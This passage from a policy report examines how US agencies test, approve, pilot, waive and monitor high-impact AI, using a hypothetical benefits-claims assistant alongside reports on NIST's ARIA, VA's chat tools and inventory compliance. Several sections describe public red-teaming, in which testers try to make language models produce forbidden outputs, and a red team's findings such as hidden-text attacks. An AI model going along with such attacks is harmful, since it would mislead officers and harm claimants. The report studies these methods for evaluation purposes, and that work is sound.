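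| Panel of advisers and interpreters | Throughout | Patterns across many clients | Claimants who have no adviser |
| Officers' corrections | From the first day of use | Wrong summaries and bad recommendations | Errors that officers don't notice |

If the claims agency could afford only two of these methods, the panel and the officers' corrections would probably be the best value. Advisers see dozens of cases each, so they can tell one client's bad luck from a pattern. Officers can see both the file and the assistant's output, which claimants can't. The agency could reach more people with a survey but wouldn't learn much about errors from it, since most claimants don't know what the assistant recommended.

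### Why complaints can't give an error rate

A low number of complaints does not by itself show that the assistant works. Suppose that 1,000 of the 50,000 claims in a year warrant a fraud check and that officers follow every recommendation. The assistant wrongly flags 1,960 (4 percent) of the 49,000 honest claims and misses 300 (30 percent) of the 1,000 that it should flag.

| | People affected | Complaints, if one flagged person in ten complains |
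|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 1,960 | 196 |
| Claims rightly flagged | 700 | 70 |
| Claims wrongly passed | 300 | 0 |

The assistant is wrong on 2,260 claims, or 4.5 percent. Only 196 complaints concern a real error, equal to 0.4 percent of claims, and they are mixed with 70 from people the agency was right to investigate. Nobody complains about the 300 claims the assistant wrongly passed, because the people who filed them were paid.

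Fewer than one in ten wrongly flagged claimants may complain. M-25-21 dropped the earlier duty to tell people about adverse decisions involving AI, so a claimant may get only a letter saying that the claim is "under review". If the money arrives five weeks later, the claimant may blame slow bureaucracy and never report a problem.

The number of complaints can also change when the error rate doesn't. If the agency rewrites the letter to mention the software and explain how to object, three in ten wrongly flagged people might complain instead of one in ten. Complaints from this group would rise from 196 to 588, and the agency would look worse because it had been more open. Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way. If people who need an interpreter complain about errors half as often as others, the assistant will seem to make half as many errors about them.

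Complaints are more useful for finding kinds of error. If three people who worked for the same farm complain about fraud checks, the agency can pull their files and see whether late pay records caused the flags. It can then draw a random sample of claims with late pay records to find out how common the problem is, as it did with the missing doctor's letter.

### Inviting the public to attack a system

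Outsiders can also look for faults on purpose. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. The following year, US agencies began trying public red-teaming themselves.

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue for public red teaming. They argue that in-house red teams often know too much about the system, use the developer's own list of harms and include too narrow a range of people. They also think standard lists of harms are too general for a particular setting. Their paper describes three exercises from late 2024, all organized by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Several of the authors work there, so this is the organizers' own account.

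| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Online pilot for NIST's ARIA program, September to October | 457 people enrolled; any US resident aged 18 or over could join | Three language models, used as a meal planner, a travel adviser and a guide to film and television |
| In person at CAMLIS, a security conference, 24 to 26 October | Two teams chosen from the pilot's 30 top scorers | Office software with generative AI, from four model owners |
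| Singapore government challenge | Participants from nine countries, in person and online | Bias across languages and cultures |

The organizers ran the first exercise as a competition in which testers tried to produce as many forbidden outputs as they could. NIST (2025) chose trivial-sounding tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones. A television spoiler represents private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. A recipe that ignores an allergy represents the risks of personalized advice, and an invented landmark represents a false statement made with confidence. Testers could also score by getting a system to withhold something it should have provided. That rule would suit the claims assistant, because omitting a helpful letter can hurt a claimant as much as inventing a fact.

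ARIA's model tests used scripted prompts, while its field testers simply tried to plan a meal or a trip. Afterward, the testers filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators read the conversations. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe this as a way to measure whether the applications were valid, meaning their output met the needs of the intended use.

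Judging the conversations was hard. The annotators made 964 decisions about whether an answer had broken a rule. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases, they had already answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question. NIST also reports a smaller, "calibrated" set, with 49 "yes" and 218 "no" decisions. "Yes" makes up 29 percent of the clear answers in the first set and 18 percent in the second. Neither figure is a failure rate, because some conversations got more than one decision and the counts mix deliberate attacks with ordinary use. Trained annotators couldn't tell whether a chatbot had broken a rule about recipes or spoilers in about one decision out of nine, so a claims agency should expect volunteers to struggle with a 40-page file.

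In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) turned the results for three of the applications into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. They used questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and annotations of 196 sessions. For each application, they averaged the answers within each kind of test (or took the median, for some field-test results) and used the worst of the three resulting scores as the overall score.

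| Application | Scripted prompts | Red team | Field test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The table shows how much the result for a single application depends on who tests it. The meal planner did badly on eight scripted prompts but fairly well with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle single automated questions poorly, or the script may not resemble real use. They also warn that the high scores came from small samples. The table can't show which application is best, because each one had a different task and the scores include no margin of error.

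Users may have missed faults in the meal planner. Field testers thought its information was accurate, giving it a risk score of 2.03 on that question, but annotators who read the field-test conversations scored it 5.12 for out-of-date information. People can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so a survey showing that 90 percent of officers like the claims assistant would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

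Ordinary users of the television guide typically said that it had definitely not revealed any spoilers, but they were lukewarm about whether it was helpful or complete. A red team that looked only for leaked spoilers would have been satisfied with the system and missed these weaknesses. The claims assistant could fail in the same way if developers made it so cautious about unsupported statements that its summaries left out much of the file.

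In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Mark Przybocki says human testers can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". NIST's pilot supports this only in part. The recurring problems that Greenberg and colleagues list are unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and broken rules. A competent internal team might also have found these, but none tested the same applications for comparison. ARIA doesn't certify products, so a vendor can't use its participation as proof that a product is safe.

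Kennedy and colleagues say that public testing brings in testers who know the norms of the places where people will use a system, gives civil society a say in what to test, and helps small companies that can't run their own red teams. They also say it would work in most countries that develop AI. One concrete benefit they report is that Singapore's exercise produced data for building new tests. But they don't report how many faults testers found in any of the exercises, so readers can't judge how productive the exercises were.

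The public did not get the full results of the conference exercise either. *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post by a participant in what appears to be that event, says the team's report on the faults it had found "was never published". The post notes that this was in January 2025, when the administration changed, but does not say whether the change was the reason. As a result, agencies that used similar software lost the chance to check for the same faults.

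The claims agency could run a small version in a day. It might pay 20 benefits advisers, interpreters and former claimants to work alongside its red team, trying invented files on a test copy of the assistant. It could usefully copy the question in NIST's questionnaire about whether testers produced any harmful result outside the assigned scenario. But asking 20 outsiders identical questions may need clearance, so the agency might prefer to hold an open discussion and take notes.

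### Learning from the system once it is running

After launch, investigators' findings give the agency better evidence than complaints do, because investigators reach a conclusion on every claim they check. In the example above, officers send them 2,660 claims and they clear 1,960 of the claimants, so the agency knows that 74 percent of the flags were wrong, whether or not anyone objected. That figure is only as reliable as the investigators' judgment. The findings also don't cover the 300 claims wrongly passed, which the agency can find only by randomly checking unflagged files.

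Appeals cover far fewer cases. OMB lets an agency meet its duty to offer appeals by extending an existing appeals process to cover AI. Most of the 1,960 wrongly flagged claimants would have nothing to appeal, because the agency paid them in the end. People with strong cases or good advisers are more likely to appeal, so if 100 people appeal denied claims and 40 win, it doesn't follow that 40 percent of all denials were wrong.

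The reasons for the 40 reversals are more informative than the number. If a claimant won by producing a new document, the assistant may not have made an error. If the document was already in the file, the agency should check whether the summary left it out. The appeals office can record which of these happened by adding one question to its form, but only if it can see what the assistant wrote at the time.

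Officers can report problems much sooner. When an officer rejects a recommendation or corrects a summary, the software could ask them to choose a reason from a short list, such as "missed a document" or "stated something not in the file". When GSA launched an internal AI chat tool, it asked all its staff to test it and send feedback. Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, wanted to learn how the tool fit into daily work and "where adjustments are needed". GSA made the announcement at the launch, so it doesn't include what staff reported or what the agency changed.

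If officers make fewer corrections over time, the assistant may have improved, or officers may have stopped checking it. Auditors can find out which by reviewing a random sample of summaries. If they find errors in 5 percent of the sample but officers correct only 1 percent, officers are missing about four errors in five.

### Missing incident reports at Veterans Affairs

Incident reports are supposed to catch the most serious failures, but VA has a very large reporting system and has learned nothing from it about its AI chat tools. VA lets clinical staff enter patient information into two general-purpose tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff paste in clinical notes with an instruction and can copy the output into a patient's medical record.

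The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a short memo published on 15 January 2026, warned that VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. As a result, according to the memo, VA had no feedback loop and no way to detect patterns that could make the tools safer. The officials in charge of AI had also introduced the tools for clinical use without coordinating with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

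The full report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. VA's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses each year. The inspector general's staff searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

This doesn't show that the tools caused no errors. The reporting form had no category for AI, and the safety center had asked for one in 2025 but had yet to get a decision. A safety manager might file a report under what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, without knowing that a chat tool had drafted the note. VA also couldn't go back and check, because it had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI. The safety center's AI lead told the inspector general that the problem was "very tricky" and that they didn't have the best answer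 yet.

The inspector general cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent, with 44 percent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also omitted 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were serious. These figures don't come from VA's tools, and the inspector general identified a risk to patients, not a case of harm.

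Complaints from veterans would not have filled the gap. After the January memo, Task & Purpose, a military news site, quoted a Vietnam Veterans of America official as saying that the group had heard of no AI problems from its members. Patients have little reason to complain about AI if nothing in their records shows that staff used it.

VA had plenty of informal feedback. A staff discussion site called "VA GPT feedback & discussion" had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days, but nobody had the job of spotting safety problems there and passing them to the patient safety center. Staff also shared 135 instructions for the tools through an app. The inspector general classed 79 of them as clinical, mostly for drafting notes. VA didn't review the instructions or test how often they produced errors.

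This is partly because of how VA classified the tools. It classifies Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact and applies all the minimum practices to it, including feedback. It did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical instructions served a similar purpose. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can end up in a medical record.

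One VA leader defended the lighter approach by citing guidance to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight". That is a fair reading of part of M-25-21, and requiring approval for every instruction a doctor types would be unworkable. But adding a category to a form and marking the records AI helped write would hardly slow anyone down.

VA's health service responded on 19 May. It agreed with the inspector general's recommendations to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to add AI risks to existing safety programs. It agreed "in principle" with the other recommendation, to define the permitted clinical uses and who oversees them. It set April 2027 as the target for all three. The planned guidance will cover testing, impact assessments, monitoring and penalties for misuse, and the safety center is working on changes to the reporting system. After the January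 memo, the center had already gained a seat on the committee that assesses AI.

These are sensible steps, but the target date is 15 months after the first warning. A new category on the form will help only when the person filling it in knows that AI was involved. In its response, VA promises "transparency mechanisms" but doesn't say whether it will mark AI-written records, the change that would help most.

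The claims agency can easily avoid this problem by marking each file with the version of the assistant that read it and saving the original summary. Anyone who later handles a complaint, appeal or incident could then see what the assistant told the officer. The agency should also name one person to read all of these reports together, since a fault that produces one complaint, one reversal and two corrections might look minor to offices that each see only their own reports.

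### When public comment changes a decision

VA acted in response to an inspector general, not comments from patients. It is hard to tell how often public comment changes or stops a federal use of AI, because M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish the feedback they receive or explain what they did in response.

The clearest reversals have come from organized pressure. In February 2022, the IRS announced that it would stop using a private company's facial recognition to verify people opening online accounts, after members of Congress and privacy groups objected. More recently, GSA removed the ban on ideological judgments from its contract clause after companies and others criticized its drafts, though this changed the terms for buying AI rather than any particular use of it. In both cases, the critics had the staff and contacts to make themselves heard, which a claimant waiting for rent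 money usually doesn't have.

To make its record easier to follow, the claims agency could publish a short list every few months of the problems people had raised, what it had changed, and what it had decided not to change and why. It could describe most problems in general terms without helping anyone commit fraud. The adviser who wrote in about late pay records could then see whether the agency had fixed the problem, and object if it hadn't.

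## Deciding to approve, pilot, waive or stop

The head of the claims division now has an impact assessment with the test results, the red team's findings and the feedback, and must decide whether officers may use the assistant. OMB requires the agency to share the independent reviewer's comments with the official who accepts the risk at the time of the decision.

The reviewer has no veto, so it helps if the comments are specific enough to be hard to ignore. An official can sign off more easily over "some concerns about sample size" than over "the test results are consistent with the assistant missing 15 percent of fraud or 31 percent, and the limit is 30". The official should also write a short reply to each comment, stating what the agency will fix and which risks it accepts. OMB doesn't ask for this, but it takes perhaps an hour and gives an inspector general a record to check if a claimant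 complains a year later.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | Conditions | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | All seven minimum practices are in place | The official who accepts the risk | Until the next scheduled reassessment or a significant modification |
| Pilot | Limited scale and duration; people can opt in and out when possible; the practices apply where practicable | The Chief AI Officer certifies it | OMB sets no maximum |
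| Waive | Meeting a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | The Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate the decision | The officer must recertify it every year |
| Stop | The use doesn't comply, and no pilot or waiver covers it | The agency | Until the use complies |

Under the 2024 memo, an agency that wasn't ready could also ask OMB for an extension. The 2025 memo has no extensions.

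OMB doesn't say how big or how long a pilot can be, so the claims agency should write both limits into the Chief AI Officer's certificate. The opt-out rule covers "individuals who may interact with the AI", which could mean only the officers. The agency should offer the choice to claimants too, since the assistant reads their files. Opting out wouldn't help fraudsters much, because an officer would read their files, as happens today.

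To waive a practice, the Chief AI Officer must assess the risks of that particular system in its setting and explain the decision in writing. A hospital might have good grounds if it would otherwise have to switch off a working alarm while it waited for an independent review, but a vendor's late test report would not be enough. The officer must report the waiver and its evidence to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. If the agency keeps the use out of its public inventory, OMB still wants it to publish the number of such uses and how many practices it has waived for each. A waiver excuses the agency only from the practices it names, so someone must still accept the remaining risk in writing.

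An agency that stops a use must do so "safely", and OMB wants a plan for this before anything goes wrong. For the claims assistant, the plan should cover who will reread the files behind open referrals and how officers will manage without the summaries. Officers need 25,000 hours a year to read 50,000 files unaided. If the agency has let half of its 40 officers go because the assistant saves time, the remaining 20 have only 12,500 hours for reading, and switching the assistant off would create a large backlog.

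### The claims assistant's file

Suppose that the official receives this evidence:

| Evidence | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 800 random claims | 44 wrong (5.5%; interval 4.1 to 7.3%) | Below the 8% limit |
| Missed fraud in 100 confirmed cases | 22 missed (22%; interval 15 to 31%) | May or may not be below the 30% limit |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 7 of 78 who used an interpreter (9.0%); 33 of 706 others (4.7%) | A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten |
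| Red team | Hidden text and invented frauds fixed; a doctor's letter still missing in 2 of 20 runs | One serious fault open |
| Feedback | A usability test with nine claimants and one meeting with advisers | No officer has used the assistant on live claims |

To grant full approval, the agency would have to ignore its own limit on missed fraud and expose every claimant who uses an interpreter to a disparity that may be real. It could still argue that it complies with M-25-21, which sets no accuracy limit. The agency has no grounds for a waiver, because officers can keep reading files as they do now while testing continues.

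That leaves stopping or a pilot. The argument for stopping is that claimants in a pilot bear the risk of a system the agency can't yet vouch for. That would be reason enough to stop if more testing on old files could answer every question, but it can answer only two. The agency can run the assistant on a fresh sample of 300 confirmed frauds. If the assistant again misses 22 percent, the interval narrows to 18 to 27 percent, below the 30 percent limit. The agency can also rerun the repaired assistant on the 200 past claims with an important letter late in the file, where it left out 60 letters before the repair. The agency should do both before the pilot and go ahead only if the missed-fraud interval is below the limit and the assistant leaves out no more than 10 letters.

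A small pilot can show what old files can't, which is how officers behave when they have a queue of claims and a confident recommendation on the screen. The agency can keep the risk to claimants low. It could choose two offices that together handle about 3,000 claims in three months, with one claimant in five using an interpreter. For the first month, the assistant would run without showing anyone its output. After that, officers would see it, but a second officer would read the whole file before any flagged claim went to investigators.

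This design also makes the group comparison practical. Nearly all claimants are honest, so experts need to judge only the flagged files, probably a little over 200, to estimate the false positive rate for each group.

The certificate should state which results would end the pilot early:

| Result | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly flags 40 or more of the roughly 600 honest claimants who use an interpreter | About 28 wrong flags would match the rate for everyone else in the test, and about 54 would match the gap |
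| Officers catch fewer than 40 of 60 errors that the agency has planted in test files | Officers who catch only half of all errors would almost never reach 40 |
| A summary invents a past fraud and neither officer notices | The safeguard has failed at the point where it matters most |

The first limit distinguishes well between a true rate of 4.7 percent and one of 9 percent. At 4.7 percent, the count has about a 2 percent chance of reaching 40, and at 9 percent it has about a 2 percent chance of staying below 40. The agency should still compare the groups directly at the end, in case the rate for everyone else has changed too.

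If none of this happens, the pilot still ends after three months. The agency then has to update the assessment, show it to the reviewer again and ask the official for full approval. If the agency let the pilot continue without doing this, it would have launched the assistant without the required safeguards.

### Relying on human review

The pilot depends on officers who actually read the files, and some officials doubt that agencies still have the resources for this. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous network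 monitoring.

Rojas works in security, and these conditions suit software that monitors a network better than software that delays money someone needs for rent. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop and compared using AI without supervision to giving a child a gun.

OMB's rule is more flexible than either position. Agencies must provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. OMB accepts that a person can't approve every action, such as when a safety mechanism has to act at once to prevent harm. But an agency with too few staff to check outputs may also struggle to hear appeals.

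There is little evidence on how often federal reviewers catch AI errors. OMB's inventory form covers whether operators receive training and whether a fail-safe exists, but not how many errors operators find. Ordinary users in NIST's pilot seem to have overlooked faults in a meal planner. Trained claims officers with the original file in front of them should do better, but each agency has to measure how much better.

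Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that Homeland Security relies on a fallacy when it cites human review to keep tools out of the high-impact tier. The article is an opinion piece, and Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. The criticism is fair wherever an agency cites human review without measuring it.

Planting errors is a cheap way to measure how often officers catch them. The claims agency could slip 60 invented files with known mistakes into officers' queues over two months. Officers who catch three-quarters of all errors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least 40 of the 60, compared with under 1 percent for officers who catch half. If they find 45, the true catch rate is probably between 63 and 84 percent, and the official can put that estimate in the assessment instead of the words "human in the loop".

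That number will change with the workload. The agency's 40 officers now have 30 minutes for each file. If 10 leave and nobody replaces them, the rest will have 22.5 minutes, which may be enough if the assistant points them to the right pages. If 20 leave, the rest will have 15 minutes, and some will probably start to approve summaries without opening the file. The approval should therefore set a minimum average reading time, such as 20 minutes, and require another test with planted errors if the average falls below it.

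If Rojas is right and an agency can't pay for review, the agency should stop counting review as a safeguard. The official would then have to ask whether the assistant is good enough without review, and the 2 runs in 20 that still omit a doctor's letter would look much more serious.

### When an approval no longer applies

An official approves a particular system for a particular use. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to set out how the agency will retest after a significant modification, but it doesn't make approval lapse automatically when the system or its use changes. Because a significant modification can make earlier test results misleading, the claims agency should state in the assessment that any such change suspends approval until the agency has retested the system.

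| Change | Do the earlier results still apply? |
|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a date format | Probably, after a quick rerun of the saved test claims |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | No. The agency has to repeat the accuracy, group and red-team tests |
| The agency rewrites the standing instructions | Not until it has rerun the saved claims and the red team's attacks |
| Average reading time falls from 20 minutes to 8 | The results for the software do, but the planted-error results don't |
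| The agency expands from two offices to all of them | Only as far as the claims and the officers elsewhere are similar |
| Another benefit program borrows the assistant | No. This is a new use case |

Small changes can also add up. If the vendor makes ten minor updates in a year, none of them considered significant, the assistant may still behave quite differently from the version the official approved. The agency should compare each update with the approved version as well as the previous one. It should also make sure it can go back to the old version, or to unaided officers, if an update fails.

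The situation in the last row of the table is more likely when offices share AI. OMB tells agencies to reuse models and code, and Homeland Security has adopted the same policy. Reuse saves money and lets a small office benefit from a larger one's testing. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that another office might take a model reviewed for one mission and use it for a different one, where the privacy and civil rights analysis "might be entirely different". OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals only for closely related uses with similar risks. A second office that handles the same benefit might qualify, but one that screens visa applicants would not.

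### The case for speed

Every condition takes time, and people who want agencies to move faster point out that waiting also does harm. OMB requires the impact assessment to cover the effects of not using the AI. Suppose the assistant cuts the average reading time from 30 minutes to 20. A three-month delay would then lose about 2,080 officer hours, enough to read more than 4,000 files unaided. The people who filed those claims might also be waiting for money to pay rent.

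OMB wants agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to write risk policies with as few requirements as responsible use allows. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has complained that acquisition and security processes take too long and leave agencies with outdated technology, FedScoop reported. Brookings says a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale because models change so quickly. Its interviews with federal technologists suggest that without support from their leaders, even talented staff may choose the safer, more conventional option. A State Department official told Will that StateChat saves staff about two hours a week on average, by the department's own estimate.

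The Department of the Interior (2026) goes further in its guidance on buying AI. It sensibly tells acquisition teams to treat high-impact and low-impact uses differently and to reuse existing security and safety reviews. It also suggests exploring rewards, such as recognition and bonuses, for "responsible risk acceptance tied to acceleration".

The bonuses are reasonable, since an official may be blamed for approving a tool that fails, while nobody notices the benefits lost when a tool is never adopted. But an official who can earn a bonus only by approving a tool has a reason to discount the reviewer's comments. An agency could reward well-documented approvals and refusals alike.

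The potential time savings are a reason to move quickly, but not to skip the tests. An 800-claim accuracy test takes 800 hours of investigators' time, while an assistant that saves 10 minutes a file would save about 8,300 hours a year. Much of the delay in a project like this is likely to come from waiting for a contract, a security approval or a reviewer with a free week. An agency can reduce the delay by naming the reviewer early and building the test sample while lawyers negotiate the contract.

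### What happened at the deadlines

Agencies have faced two deadlines for putting the safeguards in place, and many missed both. The first, under the earlier memo, was 1 December 2024. According to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, OMB granted extensions of up to a year to 206 of the 227 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety by that month. Agencies most often wanted more time to complete independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and carry out impact assessments. OMB considered their reasons, how they would manage the risks in the meantime, and whether switching the AI off would interrupt critical services.

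Extensions for nine uses in ten suggest that the deadline was unrealistic, that agencies hadn't taken it seriously, or both. M-25-21 then set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. A system that received an extension could therefore have run for 16 months past the original deadline without all of its safeguards.

Few agencies seem to have used waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 compliance plans, nearly all of which described a waiver process, but no agency said it had granted a waiver. The Energy Department's inventory later listed one for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Chief AI Officer had waived the tool's independent review, although M-25-21 didn't require one because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact.

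When the April 2026 deadline passed, agencies had responded in very different ways, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported after contacting 28 of them:

- Veterans Affairs filled in the nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.
- The Labor Department said that it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the standards.
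- The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.
- The Environmental Protection Agency removed the label from a records management system. Its one deployed high-impact use still didn't meet all the requirements.
- NASA said that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and monitoring was still in development.
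- Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had not posted updates.

Some of the relabeling may be right, since an office assistant like Copilot needn't be a principal basis for any decision. But an agency that removes the label no longer has to fill in the fields, so relabeling gave agencies that had run out of time an easy way to look compliant.

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of high-impact uses deployed across the government lacked some required information about safeguards in the 2025 inventory. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally rebuilt from the data that OMB publishes on GitHub, covers all 445 high-impact uses, deployed or not. It lists 45 with completed pre-deployment testing, 82 with testing in progress and 318 with no answer. Only 16 of the 445 have an established appeal process.

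Agencies may have tested more than 45 systems. OMB requires only fully deployed high-impact uses to fill in the safeguard fields, so many of the 318 blanks may belong to pilots and unfinished projects that didn't have to fill them in. AI Analytics also had to sort agencies' varied wording into a few categories, and it publishes blanks as "not stated" rather than "no". OMB's combined file first appeared in April, so it may lack later corrections. The 85 percent figure covers only deployed uses, so blanks from pilots and unfinished projects don't affect it, but it includes systems with complete test records if one other field is blank.

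What a reader can infer about testing depends on both the stage and the answer:

| Stage | Entry under "testing" | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or pre-deployment | Blank | Nothing, because OMB doesn't require an answer |
| Deployed | Blank | The agency hasn't reported what it must. It may or may not have tested |
| Deployed | In progress | The system went into use before the agency finished testing it |
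| Deployed | Completed | The agency says that it tested. The entry doesn't show how, or whether the system passed |

Before the current safeguards existed, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022. Gaps in an inventory do not necessarily mean that an agency has neglected risk management. Sorelle Friedler, the computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, noticed that Veterans Affairs' 2025 inventory gave less detail about risk management than the previous year's, but said that the department might be taking the same care without publishing it.

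An "in progress" answer for a deployed system is more serious, because the agency itself is saying that the work isn't done. ICE gave that answer in every safeguard field for a tool that captures and analyzes license plates, which had been operational since September 2025. When Homeland Security updated its inventory in late July 2026, ICE had moved the tool back to "pilot" and deleted those answers, according to FedScoop. ICE gave no reason. A pilot is exempt only if it is limited in scale and duration, and the inventory doesn't show that this one is.

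Other entries in the same update were better. Homeland Security filled in most of the missing safeguards and raised one airport screening tool to high-impact. It also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It explained in writing why a database used in visa screening was no longer high-impact. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without explanation and erased its earlier answers about safeguards.

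*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that Homeland Security and ICE have fallen short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The deleted inventory entries support this argument. An agency that lowers a tool's risk label or moves it back to pilot should keep its old answers on the page and add the date and reason for the change, so that readers can tell a correction from an evasion.

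### Homeland Security's waiver power

Homeland Security's revised AI directive, in force since September 2026, also gives the department's Chief AI Officer the broader power to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

The department kept, with minimal changes, a ban on using AI for improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". The January 2025 version also barred staff from relying solely on AI to take enforcement action or deny a benefit, according to Edwards (2025), in *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition*.

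The directive limits the new power by requiring waivers to be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the officer presumably can't use the directive to avoid that memo's conditions. To excuse a high-impact use from testing, for example, the officer would still need a written risk assessment, yearly recertification and a report to OMB. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses, so the limit gives little protection to department bans that go further than the law.

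Bowman told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and objected that the officer can grant a waiver that never expires, without telling Congress or the public and without an outside check by privacy or civil rights staff. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, thinks any capable officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

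A recent ICE contract gives their concern some practical basis. In September, ICE awarded $125 million for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible criminal behavior in advance. ICE said it would assess whether any use of AI under the contract was consistent with the directive. That is less reassuring now that the directive allows exceptions to its own bans, although Wilkinson's article doesn't report that the officer has granted any.

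The new power lets one official make an exception to these bans without changing the published text, so outsiders would have no reason to suspect that a ban no longer applied to a particular system. The department wrote the bans itself and could have allowed the same uses by repealing them. It could answer much of the criticism by giving each waiver an end date and publishing a summary, as M-25-21 already requires when an agency waives one of the seven minimum practices.
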